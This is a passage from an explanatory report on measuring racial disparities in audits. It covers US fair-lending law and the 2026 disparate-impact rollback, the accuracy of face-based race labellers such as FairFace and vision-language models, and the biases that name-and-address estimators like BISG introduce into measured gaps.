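Any lender may also ask applicants for their race or ethnicity as part of a "self-test" of its own compliance with the ECOA. It must tell them that they need not answer, that it is monitoring its compliance, and that it may not discriminate based on their answer or refusal to answer. If it plans to infer missing answers from applicants' appearance or surnames, it must tell them that too. NCRC (2022), a coalition that campaigns for fair lending, argued that lenders could use these answers to check how accurately they estimate their own customers'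 race and ethnicity.

The statute, as published on govinfo, protects a lender's self-test results from disclosure unless the lender releases them voluntarily or cites them in its defence. Outsiders are therefore unlikely to see bad results.

### Federal retreat from disparate impact

Disparate impact is a legal claim against a policy that looks neutral but harms one group disproportionately and has no legitimate justification. Proving such a claim requires statistics by group, which gives companies a reason to measure their results by race. An April 2025 executive order made it federal policy to eliminate this form of liability as far as possible.

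In lending, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) carried out this policy. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026 and provides that the ECOA does not allow disparate-impact claims. The CFPB reasons that the statute lacks the language about effects that led the Supreme Court to accept such claims under other laws. The Court has never ruled on whether the ECOA allows them. But a 1976 Senate report, which the CFPB quotes, stated that courts and agencies were free to look at the effects of a lender's practices, and regulators relied on that history for almost fifty years.

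Two sets of plaintiffs are challenging the rule. The first sued before the rule took effect but did not ask the court to suspend it. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments in that case will continue into January 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second case in October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

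Other agencies have dropped similar rules. The Transportation Department did so in June (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026) and the Education Department in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Department of Health and Human Services has made an equivalent change (KFF, *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026). These rules applied to organisations that receive federal money. The Supreme Court decided in 2001 that private citizens cannot sue under such rules, so few others can enforce them if an agency stops. Federal agencies also have fewer staff to pursue the claims that remain. The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division lost about 75 percent of its lawyers between January 2025 and spring 2026, according to Walk's *Remedies Abandoned*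 (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

Disparate-impact claims are still allowed in some fields. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* warns lenders not to abandon disparate-impact analysis, because they are still liable under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. The Supreme Court's 1971 decision allowing such claims in employment also stands. However, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission is close to withdrawing its guidelines on them.

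Mortgage lenders still have to ask about race and still have a legal reason to study the answers. A credit card company is allowed to ask about race to test its compliance with the ECOA, but if the ECOA no longer covers unintended effects, a test that looks only for those effects may not count as a compliance test.

### Risks to the people who answer

Privacy laws deal mainly with exposure, one of several risks that Andrus and Villeneuve identify. Someone who obtains race data can use it to target people, who can sometimes be re-identified even after their names are removed. Data about some people can also expose others who never shared anything. For example, US immigration authorities bought phone location data to model the movements of undocumented immigrants.

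Organisations can also misuse data by putting them to new uses. In 2019 the US government developed PATTERN, a program that used prisoners' criminal histories and demographic data to assess their risk of reoffending and guide rehabilitation. In March 2020 officials told the Bureau of Prisons to use it to help decide which prisoners to move to home confinement during the pandemic, although nobody had collected the data for that purpose.

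Misclassification is a risk even when people report their own race, because an audit based on self-identified race can miss discrimination based on observed race. People also lose control over how their answers are used, because the company that holds the data decides what counts as unfair. Andrus and Villeneuve describe how insurers used group statistics to argue that it was fair to charge some groups more. A company could likewise choose a fairness test that its system already passes.

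### Storing labels safely

The simplest safeguard is to store labels in a separate database, under codes instead of names, and to keep them from anyone who makes decisions about the people they describe. A company can go further by having a trusted third party collect the labels, so that the company never holds them. Meta and Airbnb have explored such arrangements.

A method called secure multiparty computation can keep each person's label hidden even from the third parties. Suppose three refused applicants have the labels 1, 0 and 1, where 1 means Black. A program splits each label into two random-looking numbers that add up to it: 57 and −56, 12 and −12, 80 and −79. One organisation receives the first number of each pair and another receives the second. Their totals are 149 and −147, which add up to 2, so two of the applicants are Black. Neither organisation can work out which two unless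 they combine their records. They should also refuse to report on very small groups, since a total for one person reveals that person's label.

Other methods protect the data or the published results. Under k-anonymity, the data holder makes details such as age less precise until each person has the same combination of details as at least a set number of others. Differential privacy adds random noise to the results, so they would look almost the same if any one person were missing. Both methods can distort an audit, especially for small groups.

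None of these techniques gives people a say in how a company uses their answers. For that, Andrus and Villeneuve suggest data cooperatives, whose members pool their data and jointly govern it, and data trusts, in which an independent trustee manages the data. They doubt that many will form unless outside pressure makes companies use them. In the EU, a company that relies on Article 4a may not give other parties access to the data, so a third-party arrangement would probably need a different legal basis, such as explicit consent.

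### Whether to collect at all

The main argument for collecting labels is that discrimination is hard to find without them. Companies often learn of it only when a user's complaint becomes public, and then fix that one problem. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many US states and local authorities failed to record patients' race, which largely hid the greater danger to Black, Indigenous and Latino communities until the data improved.

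Sceptics reply that data do not make anyone act, and that interviews and small studies can also reveal unequal treatment. In some cases the system itself may be the problem. Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision-Making and Its Consequences* gives the example of risk scores that help decide whether to jail people before trial, where collecting race data could turn a debate about whether to use the scores into one about how to adjust them. This is a good reason not to collect data for certain systems, but it is weaker as a general objection, because a person turned down by a bank cannot see how it treated other applicants, and interviews will rarely show this.

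The main argument against collecting labels is that the people it should help also have the most to lose if the data leak or a government demands them. Supporters can answer that companies can guess race from names and addresses anyway, and that people can neither see nor correct those guesses. But a person's own answer is usually more accurate than a guess, which makes it more useful both to an auditor and to someone who wants to target that person. The case for collecting is strongest when the company has a particular decision to check, a date for deleting the labels and an outside body that will see the result.

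### Collect, estimate or recruit

An auditor can choose a method by working through these steps.

1. Decide what would change if the audit found a gap. If nothing would, do not collect labels.
2. Ask whether volunteers could stand in for real users. They often can for speech or face recognition, where the software can process a recruited person much as it would a customer. Volunteers can consent, state their own race and receive payment. To distinguish an error rate of 5 percent from one of 10 percent reliably, the auditor needs about 430 people in each group. For 1 and 2 percent, the number rises to about 2,300. Recruits should use ordinary phones and microphones, or the test may miss errors that customers experience.
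3. If the audit concerns real decisions, such as loans or job offers, volunteers are a poor substitute for the actual applicants. Check whether the law allows the question. A US mortgage lender must ask, a credit card company needs the self-test exception, and a company in the EU needs explicit consent, Article 4a or another exception.
4. If the law allows it, ask before the decision and then compare the outcomes of people who answered with those of people who declined. If they differ much, report a range.
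5. If the law bars the question or too few people answer, consider estimating race, after checking that the law permits this too. Test the estimates on people whose own answers are available, and report how often they are wrong for each group.
6. If none of these methods is lawful and accurate enough, report that nobody has measured the gap. A missing measurement is not evidence that the system treats groups equally.

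## Labelling faces by race

Large face datasets mostly come from the web, where photographs seldom come with the person's self-reported race. Their builders therefore use observed race. They pay annotators to label photographs, train a classifier on the annotators' votes, and use the classifier to label more images. Many researchers skip the first two steps and use FairFace, a public dataset with a ready-made classifier.

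### How FairFace got its labels

For *FairFace*, Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) collected 108,501 images, mostly from the photo-sharing site Flickr, aiming for a dataset that white faces did not dominate. After labelling a first random batch of 7,125 faces, they estimated the racial mix of each country's photographs and adjusted how many they took from each country. Once they had enough white faces, they stopped taking images from the United States and Europe.

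"FairFace" starts from the US census categories but treats Latino as a race that an observer can judge from a face. It also separates Middle Eastern, East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian people, on the grounds that they look clearly distinct. It drops the Native American and Pacific Islander categories because very few examples turned up during data collection. Seven labels remain: White, Black, Latino, Middle Eastern, East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian. A classifier trained on these labels cannot label anyone Native American or mixed race.

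Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, labelled each face. If at least two agreed, their answer became the label. If all three differed, three more workers labelled the face, and the researchers discarded the image if the new workers did not agree either. The researchers then trained a model on the labels, ran it on the same images and checked by hand any image where the model's label differed from the workers' label. This check catches careless votes but not a mistake that most workers make in the same way, because the model learns that mistake too.

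Voting also hides disagreement among workers. Suppose 50 percent of workers would label a face Latino, 30 percent White and 20 percent Middle Eastern. Under the FairFace rule, that face has about a 59 percent chance of entering the dataset as Latino, 25 percent as White and 12 percent as Middle Eastern, and a 3 percent chance of being discarded. Whichever label wins looks as certain as one that every worker chose.

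Researchers usually measure agreement between annotators with kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If two annotators agree on 80 percent of faces and chance would give 50 percent, kappa is (80 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 0.6. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) reports almost perfect agreement between annotators on gender but only moderate agreement on ethnicity, and suggests that even the moderate figure may be inflated because the annotators had similar backgrounds.

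### What the accuracy figures mean

Kärkkäinen and Joo tested their classifier on 21,000 faces from tweets, news photographs and pictures of protests, none of which they had used in training. The table gives averages over the three sources.

| Category | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| White | 92.8% |
| Black | 81.5% |
| East Asian | 76.4% |
| Middle Eastern | 74.2% |
| Indian | 61.1% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.6% |
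| Latino | 24.7% |

Overall accuracy was 81.5 percent, which hides the poor results in the last two rows. In the news photographs, the classifier correctly labelled only 15.2 percent of Southeast Asian faces.

"Correctly" here means that the classifier gave the same label as Mechanical Turk workers. If the workers took a Latina for white and the classifier did too, that counted as a success. The 24.7 percent is therefore the classifier's success rate on faces that the workers saw as Latino. The test did not measure its success rate on people who call themselves Latino, which could be higher or lower.

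Accuracy also depends on the number of categories. *Racial bias, colorism, and overcorrection* (2025) found 94.8 percent agreement between FairFace and human raters, but with only two categories, Black and non-Black. In *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025), the best classifier reached 95.8 percent with four ethnic groups. Neither result shows that labels with seven categories are reliable.

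### One face, four classifiers

Several datasets have a "White" or an "Asian" category, but their annotators may have meant different things by it. Khan and Fu (2021) tested this in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, using four datasets that researchers use to study fairness. They reduced the labels to Black, White, Asian and South Asian, merging FairFace's East Asian and Southeast Asian categories into Asian. They then trained four classifiers of the same design, one on each dataset, and applied them all to the same faces.

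| Training dataset | Faces | People | Accuracy on its own photographs | Accuracy on the other three datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFW | 20,000 | 800 | 90.3% | 72.2% |
| FairFace | 71,781 | 71,781 | 85.7% | 81.0% |
| LAOFIW | 9,906 | 9,906 | 80.9% | 76.5% |
| RFW | 40,573 | 11,400 | 93.0% | 80.8% |

Every classifier did worse on datasets other than the one it was trained on, though all four had clearly learned something in common. Their agreement, measured by kappa and averaged over the datasets, was 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for White. In individual datasets, it ranged from 0.90 for the Black faces in RFW to 0.44 for the White faces in FairFace.

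The classifiers disagreed repeatedly about the same people rather than about an occasional bad picture. Khan and Fu could check this because BFW and RFW hold several photographs of each person. In every category, the classifiers almost always agreed on some people and kept disagreeing on others.

Khan and Fu then divided each dataset into three parts and trained a classifier on each part. Classifiers trained on parts of the same dataset agreed with one another slightly more, on average, than the four original classifiers had, even though each had only a third of the data. LAOFIW was an exception. Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets follow different rules for assigning race. That is likely, but the experiment does not prove it, because the three parts of a dataset share a source of photographs as well as annotators.

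The classifiers were tested on photographs of eight ethnic groups to find out which faces count as typical. They agreed almost perfectly on Koreans (0.96) and Icelanders (0.94), and nearly as well on Gambians (0.89). Agreement was lower for Bengalis (0.70) and Ethiopians (0.58), and lower still for Sardinians (0.49), Filipinos (0.47) and the Baloch of western South Asia (0.35). Among people labelled White, the classifiers were most likely to agree on those with blond hair. The figures are rough because each group had only 27 to 49 photographs, but the differences between groups are large enough to matter.

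These results suggest that the high agreement on Black faces may only reflect a lack of hard cases in the datasets. Khan and Fu suspect that the datasets contain a narrow range of Black people. Most Black Americans have roots in West or Central Africa, so a collection that relies heavily on American photographs would include few East Africans.

### Checking against people's own answers

The Chicago Face Database, a set of research portraits, records how the people in it describe their own race. In *What is socially constructed about race?*, Osanami Törngren, Nyström and Moriuchi (2026) showed 24 faces from the database to students in three countries and analysed 80 students' answers. The table shows how often the students chose the race that the person pictured had reported.

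| Self-identified race | Students in Japan | Students in Sweden | Students in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 87% | 93% | 92% |
| Black | 55% | 78% | 81% |
| Latino | 33% | 47% | 52% |
| White | 96% | 97% | 93% |

These faces should have been easy to label, because the researchers had left out people whom earlier raters found untypical of their group. The students could also answer "Middle Eastern" or "Mixed", and many did. In Sweden, 42 percent of the answers for Latino faces were "Middle Eastern". Osanami Törngren and colleagues connect this with Sweden's large Syrian and Iraqi population. A company that hires annotators in another country may get different labels for the same photographs.

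Officials also mislabel similar groups when they assign race without relying on photographs. *Transition to the new race/ethnicity data collection standards* compares the race that observers had recorded for US veterans with the veterans' own answers. Observers had recorded as white 98 percent of white veterans, 58 percent of American Indians and Alaska Natives, and 47 percent of Asians and Pacific Islanders. FairFace leaves out two groups, Native Americans and Pacific Islanders, so an auditor who relies on it will not see either group.

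### Vision-language models as labellers

A vision-language model can answer questions about an image in words, so it can replace the paid annotators. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* used three such models. The researchers searched image captions for countries and other terms linked to each of seven groups, then had the models label a million of the matching images for each group. They kept the images on which all three models agreed, trained a classifier on 25,000 per group, and used it to label about 200 million pictures of people.

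The classifier was right on 87.4 percent of test images, but those too were images on which the three models had agreed, so the test left out many of the doubtful ones. A fairer check used two human annotators and 648 images. Kappa was 0.638 between the classifier and the humans, and 0.654 between the two humans. The classifier therefore agreed with the humans about as well as they agreed with each other, which is probably the most anyone can expect of a label based on appearance. It labelled the race of over half the people in the collection "unclear".

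Other models do much worse. In *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026) asked nine models to choose among FairFace's seven categories for 1,988 faces. The best, InternVL2.5, matched the FairFace label 69 percent of the time when the picture included some background. It matched 92 percent of East Asian and 90 percent of Black faces, but only 54 percent of Latino and 42 percent of Southeast Asian faces. The worst model matched 24 percent overall and no Southeast Asian faces. All nine are small open models, so larger commercial ones may do better.

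FairFace's own labels are doubtful for Latino and Southeast Asian faces, and errors in those labels may account for some of these mismatches. But they cannot explain why models make different mistakes. One model labelled 63 percent of Latino faces East Asian, while a closely related model, trained in the same way but built on a different language model, labelled most Latino faces Indian or White.

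The image background also affects the labels. When Atabuzzaman and Thomas widened the crop around each face, the accuracy of an older model called LLaVA rose from 24 to 52 percent on Latino faces and fell from 80 to 62 percent on White ones. Its answers evidently depended partly on clothes or surroundings. Using these cues may raise accuracy, but it also means that the same person can be assigned a different race when their clothes or surroundings change.

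Higher figures come from easier tests. In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), FairFace and CLIP (a model that matches images to text) each labelled 95 to 96 percent of faces correctly. The test used generated faces, which may mostly show typical members of each group, and had only four categories. It left out Middle Eastern and Latino because classifiers often confuse them with other groups.

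### What an audit inherits

Suppose an auditor tests a labeller on 600 volunteers who have stated their own race, with these results.

| Self-identified race | Labelled White | Labelled Black | Labelled Latino |
|---|---|---|---|
| White (200) | 184 | 0 | 16 |
| Black (200) | 4 | 172 | 24 |
| Latino (200) | 96 | 24 | 80 |

Each row of this confusion matrix shows how members of one group were classified. The labeller identifies 92 percent of white volunteers as white but only 40 percent of Latino volunteers as Latino.

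The auditor now uses the labeller on 10,000 customers of a website that checks profile photographs. Of these, 8,000 are white, 1,000 are Black and 1,000 are Latino. The labeller marks 1,160 customers as Latino, which is close to the true number, but only 400 of them are Latino. Most of the other 760 are white, because even a small error rate produces many wrong labels in a large group.

Suppose also that the website wrongly rejects 10 percent of Latino customers' photographs and 2 percent of everyone else's. The auditor would measure error rates of about 4.8 percent for Latino customers and 2.5 percent for white ones, so the measured gap would be just over 2 points instead of 8. The gap would shrink less if the website wrongly rejected a higher share of the Latino faces that the labeller recognises as Latino than of those it mislabels.

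Some auditors merge the groups that the labeller confuses. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, used FairFace to audit 56,000 faces from eight image generators. FairFace performed much worse on Latino and Indian people in the Chicago portraits than on other groups, so they combined Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces as "Others". Nineteen human raters confused the same three groups with one another. The merged figures are more reliable, but they cannot show whether a generator almost never produces Indian faces. Wei and colleagues think that detecting this would take a different method rather than a better classifier.

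How a classifier learned its categories can also affect an audit's results. In the LAION collection, people labelled Middle Eastern appear with crime-related captions at about three times their usual rate. The classifier had learned that category from images whose captions contained related terms. If many of those images were war photographs, it may have learned to treat uniforms or ruined streets as signs of a Middle Eastern person, which would inflate the result. The finding may well be true, but it needs to be checked on faces cropped from their surroundings.

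Claims that a dataset is balanced have a similar weakness, because they depend on the categories used. A set of 7,000 photographs with 1,000 from each FairFace category would contain 3,000 Asian, 2,000 White, 1,000 Black and 1,000 Hispanic people under the 1997 US standard. Under Khan and Fu's four categories, the Latino and Middle Eastern people would have no obvious place. Equal totals also don't ensure variety within each group, since the 1,000 Black faces might not include any Ethiopians.

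### Before relying on the labels

The first thing to check is agreement between annotators, calculated for each category, since a good average can hide a category on which they mostly guess. It also helps to keep the individual votes, count the discarded images and recruit annotators from the groups in question. *VALID* (2023), a study of computer-drawn characters, found that Middle Eastern participants recognised Middle Eastern characters 68 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for other participants.

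The next step is to test the labels on people who have stated their own race. The Chicago portraits are a convenient start, and a later expansion of the *Chicago Face Database* adds multiracial people, for whom most labellers have no category. But studio portraits are easier to label than snapshots, so the auditor also needs volunteers' photographs that resemble the images in the audit. With 100 people in a group, a measured accuracy of 50 percent could be off by about 10 points either way. With 400, the margin is about 5 points.

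The auditor then draws up a confusion matrix, which shows what share of each group the labeller recognises and what share of the people it assigns to a group belong there. The second figure depends on the mix of people, so it needs to be recalculated for the population under audit. Repeating the audit with another labeller shows whether the measured gap between groups depends on the labeller as well as the system. If the gap changes much, it does. Even if the gap stays the same, the two labellers may share a mistake that only the volunteers' own answers can reveal.

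## Estimating race from names and addresses

Many American lenders that are barred from asking applicants their race estimate it from names and addresses. The standard method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), gives each person a probability of belonging to each racial group. These probabilities often work well for estimating how many people are in each group, but the usual ways of using them to compare outcomes between groups can underestimate a real gap by more than half.

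The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau relied on BISG in several car-loan cases, beginning with Ally Bank in 2013. Critics doubted that such estimates could support cases with large financial consequences. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) notes that insurance regulators are now turning to inferred race as well, and that a draft testing framework in Colorado and a circular in New York both allow its use.

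### How BISG works

The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, developed BISG to test for unfair treatment. Appel, Borden and colleagues, in *Promises and Limits of Inferring Protected-Class Data for Disparate Impact Testing*, describe the two Census Bureau tables it needs. One gives the racial mix of people with each surname, for surnames that at least 100 people share. The other gives the racial mix of small areas called block groups. For each race, a program multiplies two figures:

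P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

The first figure is the share of people with the surname who belong to that race. The second is the share of all people of that race who live in the area. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The program divides each product by the sum of the products so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The formula comes from Bayes' theorem, but the exact version would use P(place | race, surname) as its second figure. This is the share of people with that race and surname who live in the area. The census tables do not contain it, so BISG assumes that surname and place are independent within each race. Under this assumption, for example, Black people named Washington are spread across areas in the same proportions as Black people named Jackson.

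Half the people with a hypothetical surname are Black and half are White. An applicant with this surname lives in an area that is home to 0.004 percent of the country's Black residents and 0.001 percent of its White residents. Multiplying the surname share by the area share gives 0.5 × 0.004 = 0.002 for Black and 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005 for White, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.0005), or 0.8. If the area's share of the country's White residents were instead four times its share of the country's Black residents, the probability would be 0.2.

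Analysts can easily confuse P(place | race) with the area's racial mix. If the country has 40 million Black and 200 million White residents, the first area has 1,600 Black and 2,000 White residents. BISG still gives a 0.8 probability that the person is Black, because a surname with equal numbers of Black and White holders is five times as common among Black people. An analyst who multiplied by the area's racial shares would get 0.44, because both the surname figures and the area's shares reflect the larger White population, which would then be counted twice.

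### From probabilities to a gap

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants who each have a 0.8 probability of being Black and 100 who each have a 0.2 probability, and that these probabilities are exactly right. It approves 50 percent of Black applicants and 75 percent of White applicants, so the true gap is 25 percentage points.

| | 100 applicants at 0.8 | 100 applicants at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 80 | 20 |
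| White applicants | 20 | 80 |
| Black applicants approved | 40 | 10 |
| White applicants approved | 15 | 60 |
| All applicants approved | 55 | 70 |

An auditor who has only the probabilities can see the last row but not the four above it. Most auditors give each person a hard label, meaning their single most likely race. The first 100 applicants are all labelled Black and the other 100 are all labelled White, so the auditor compares 55 percent with 70 percent and reports a gap of 15 points. This is smaller than the true gap because one-fifth of the people in each group are mislabelled and belong in the other.

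Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) derive the general rule for two groups in *ℓBISG*. If names do not affect the outcome within a race, the gap shrinks in proportion to the sum of the two error shares, even when the underlying probabilities are perfect. Here the shares add up to 40 percent, so the 25-point gap shrinks by 10 points.

Weighting uses the whole probability instead. Each applicant at 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a White one. The Black approval rate is then (0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 70) / 100 = 58 percent, and the White rate is 67 percent, a gap of only 9 points. Weighting does worse than hard labels here because it mixes the groups more. Black applicants supply 68 percent of the weight counted as Black (0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20), but make up 80 percent of the people hard-labeled "Black".

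Averaging the probabilities gives much more accurate group counts than assigning hard labels. When Chasalow and colleagues applied BISG to Florida voters, hard labels overstated the White share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2 points. Averaging understated the White share by only 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8 points.

Regressing approval on the probability of being Black recovers the full gap. Approval falls by 15 points as the probability rises by 0.6, from 0.2 to 0.8, so the regression predicts a fall of 15 / 0.6 = 25 points from a probability of 0 to a probability of 1. The regression line runs from 75 percent approval at 0 to 50 percent at 1, which are the true rates for White and Black applicants.

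*Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (Kurbucz, 2026) sets out two main conditions for this result. The probabilities must be calibrated, so that 80 of every 100 people given a 0.8 probability of being Black are Black. Within each race, the average outcome must also not vary with the probability. Hard labels fail the first condition because they treat everyone labeled "Black" as certain to be Black, when nobody in this example has a 100 percent chance of being so. They also make the result look more certain than it is. In Kurbucz's main simulation, the confidence interval from hard labels was 39 percent narrower than the correct one and contained the true value only 1 percent of the time.

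### When the regression is wrong

Suppose the lender ignores race but approves 55 percent of applicants in the first area and 70 percent in the second. The auditor would see the same records as before, but the true approval rates would now be 58 percent for Black applicants and 67 percent for White applicants. Weighting would correctly give a 9-point gap. The regression would still give 25 points, which is wrong because approval depends on address within each race.

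Weighting gives correct estimates when race makes no difference to the outcome among people with the same surname and address. This assumption is poorly suited to detecting discrimination, because it rules out the possibility that a lender treats Black and White neighbours with the same surname differently. It suits outcomes that depend only on place, such as an insurance premium that is the same for everyone in a ZIP code.

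Without either assumption, the records fit anything from a 55-point advantage for White applicants to a 25-point advantage for Black applicants. The gap is 55 points if all 20 White applicants in the first area were approved and no Black applicants in the second were. Black applicants have the 25-point advantage if they got as many of the approvals as possible. Xin and colleagues cite work by Kallus and others showing that the data usually fit a range of gaps when nobody observes race and outcome together.

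BIRDiE, a method from McCartan et al. (2025), rests on the weaker assumption that, among people of the same race in the same place, surname makes no difference to the outcome. It allows outcomes to differ between places and uses the variation in surnames within each place. It also uses outcomes to refine the race probabilities. In an example from Appel and colleagues, Black voters in a state lean Democratic, so BIRDiE gives a registered Democrat there a slightly higher probability of being Black than BISG alone would.

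This assumption can fail too. Asian Americans named Gupta are more likely than other Asian Americans to have high incomes, so in an audit of lending, surname would matter even among Asian Americans. The assumption also fails if an employer reacts to the name itself, so that two Black applicants with different surnames have different chances of an interview. Researchers have shown such reactions by sending out identical applications under different names.

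Poorly calibrated probabilities cause a separate error. If only 70 of the 100 applicants given a 0.8 probability of being Black were Black, and 30 of the 100 given a 0.2 probability were, the original lender would approve 57.5 percent of the first group and 67.5 percent of the second. The regression would then estimate a gap of about 17 points instead of the true 25.

### Whom BISG mislabels

BISG is especially error-prone for Black Americans, because many have surnames that are also common among White people. During slavery, many Black people adopted their owners' surnames or were forced to take them. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) tested several methods on 19,998 North Carolina voters who had stated their own race. Using surnames alone, standard software labelled 82 percent of Black voters White and 17 percent Black. Adding each voter's census tract, a small local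 area, raised the share labelled correctly to 63 percent.

An address improves the estimate most for people who live where their group is concentrated. In the worked example, a Black applicant living in the area where White people are four times as likely to live as Black people gets a 0.2 probability of being Black and is labeled "White". Argyle and Barber found in *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records* that such errors are most common in wealthy areas. The people whom BISG correctly labels Black are therefore not a representative sample of Black people.

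According to Appel and colleagues, the census surname table covers 97 percent of Black Americans but only 86 percent of Asian Americans. For people whose surnames are missing, BISG can use only the address. A surname can also suggest the wrong group. "Lee" is common among Asian Americans, but most Florida voters named Lee are White or Black.

If the census table shows no Hispanic residents in a block, BISG gives everyone there a zero probability of being Hispanic, even someone named Hernandez. Some zeros in the census tables are wrong, because the census misses people, residents move, and the Census Bureau adds random noise to protect privacy.

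Other people have no suitable label. The usual surname table follows the older federal categories, so it has no Middle Eastern group. *STRATA* (Chalavadi, Leitch and Pastor, 2025) cites a test on Florida voters in which BISG missed 99 percent of people in the "Other" category.

### Adding names and changing the data

A variant called BIFSG also uses first names. It multiplies by a third figure, the share of people of each race who have that first name. If the applicant with a 0.8 probability of being Black has a first name twice as common among Black people as among White people, the probability rises to 0.89. In a test on 279,000 mortgage applications, adding first names raised the correlation between estimated and self-reported race from 0.71 to 0.75 for Black applicants, the largest improvement for any group.

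Another variant treats the census counts as uncertain measurements, so a count of zero no longer rules out a race, and adds names from the voter files of six southern states. Greengard and Gelman, in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023), address the independence assumption, which fails when relatives with the same surname live near one another. They add data on where each surname occurs and adjust the estimates to match the known racial mix of a state's voters. Companies often can't do the same because they don't know the racial mix of their customers.

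STRATA replaces the formula with a machine-learning model that reads a name letter by letter and combines it with 13 census measures of the neighbourhood. Chalavadi and colleagues, who work at the company aequumAI, trained it on voter records from Florida, Georgia and North Carolina and on a national file of small-business loans. They tested it on 981,288 voters from the same states. BISG labelled 28.0 percent of non-White voters White, compared with 17.8 percent for STRATA.

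This is a clear improvement, but the test favours STRATA somewhat, because its training data included other voters from the same files. On a national sample of 124,914 borrowers, also from a file used in training, STRATA labelled 9.8 percent of non-White people White. The first version of the paper gave BISG's error as 41.8 percent, but the team retracted that figure because it came from a different experiment. They also found that a coding error had dropped 81,042 Native American records from their Georgia data. They say the model is for measuring groups and should not inform decisions about individuals. They also say it reduces errors linked to neighbourhood wealth but does not remove them.

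Chasalow and colleagues developed ℓBISG, a method that works where no table of surnames by race exists. They asked Gemini, Google's language model, for surnames typical of each racial group and kept 1,000 per group. A second program clustered similar names, including names on none of the lists. The method works out how common each cluster is within each racial group by comparing places.

For example, suppose one county is 80 percent Black and 20 percent White, and another is 20 percent Black and 80 percent White. In the first county, 34 percent of people have names in a certain cluster, and in the second, 16 percent do. Then 40 percent of Black people and 10 percent of White people have such names, since 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 34 and 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 16. The usual formula then gives each person's probability of being Black or White.

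The lists varied in quality when the researchers checked them against Florida voters' own answers.

| Group | Members whose surname is on the group's list | People with a listed surname who belong to the group |
|---|---|---|
| White | 31% | 71% |
| Black | 53% | 25% |
| Hispanic | 50% | 81% |
| Asian | 39% | 17% |

The list of Black surnames included common names that many White people share. A list built from census data covered fewer Black voters (33 percent), but 46 percent of the people with a listed surname were Black. In samples of a million voters each from Florida and North Carolina, ℓBISG identified White voters almost as well as BISG did. It was less accurate for Black voters and less accurate still for Asian voters.

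The weaker labels made estimates of group differences only modestly worse. The researchers used BIRDiE to estimate the Democratic share of each racial group by county. For Black voters, the typical error with ℓBISG was 0.4 points larger than with BISG in Florida and 1.0 point smaller in North Carolina. For Asian voters, it was 0.7 points larger in Florida and 1.6 points larger in North Carolina. Ordinary BISG is already available in the United States, so ℓBISG is most useful elsewhere. The researchers also tested it on religious sects in Lebanon.

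### What happens to gaps in real data

Pipal and colleagues could check each estimator against the true figures because North Carolina's voter file records both self-reported race and party. In their sample, 73.3 percent of Black voters and 20.4 percent of White voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 52.9 points. Hard labels understated this gap by 36 to 65 percent, depending on the tool, and weighting understated it by 58 to 81 percent. BIRDiE, with BISG probabilities based on surname and county, estimated the gap at 54.1 points, which was 1.2 points too high.

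The estimator therefore mattered more than the labelling tool, as in the lending example. The test covered only one state and one outcome, and the sample had equal numbers of Black, White and Hispanic voters. The test also favoured BIRDiE, because Pipal and colleagues found no sign that voters with more typically Black surnames registered differently from others of the same race and county.

Their results also suggest a way to check estimates without racial labels, by running BIRDiE with several ways of handling counties and comparing the answers. With probabilities based only on surnames, the answers from the three ways they tried differed by up to 14.9 points, and the worst was 12 points from the truth. With tract-level probabilities, the answers differed by 4.3 points, and the worst was 2.3 points off. Wide disagreement is a warning that the answers may be wrong, but close agreement does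 not prove they are right.

Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, found that BISG errors made racial gaps in small-business loan approval look 43 percent smaller. The bias was greater for traditional lenders than for online ones. They concluded that regulating by self-identified race would increase lending to Black borrowers but shift it towards affluent areas, partly because a lender judged by BISG gets little credit for approving Black applicants whom BISG labels White, and these applicants often live in affluent areas. According to Xin and colleagues, the comparison used race judged from images, so the 43 percent figure also depends partly on those labels.

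Estimated race can also exaggerate gaps. Xin and colleagues cite two studies of mortgage data that found larger disparities with BISG than with self-reported race. In their own study, they matched North Carolina voters, whose self-reported race was known, to car insurance premiums by ZIP code. They then ran the kind of regression a regulator might use, replacing self-reported race with estimated race. Each group's result combined the true results for several groups, which tends to pull the estimates towards those of the majority. The labelling errors also varied with the ZIP code's racial mix and wealth, and remained linked to premiums after the researchers controlled for other factors. The measured gap could shrink or grow, depending on which effect was stronger.

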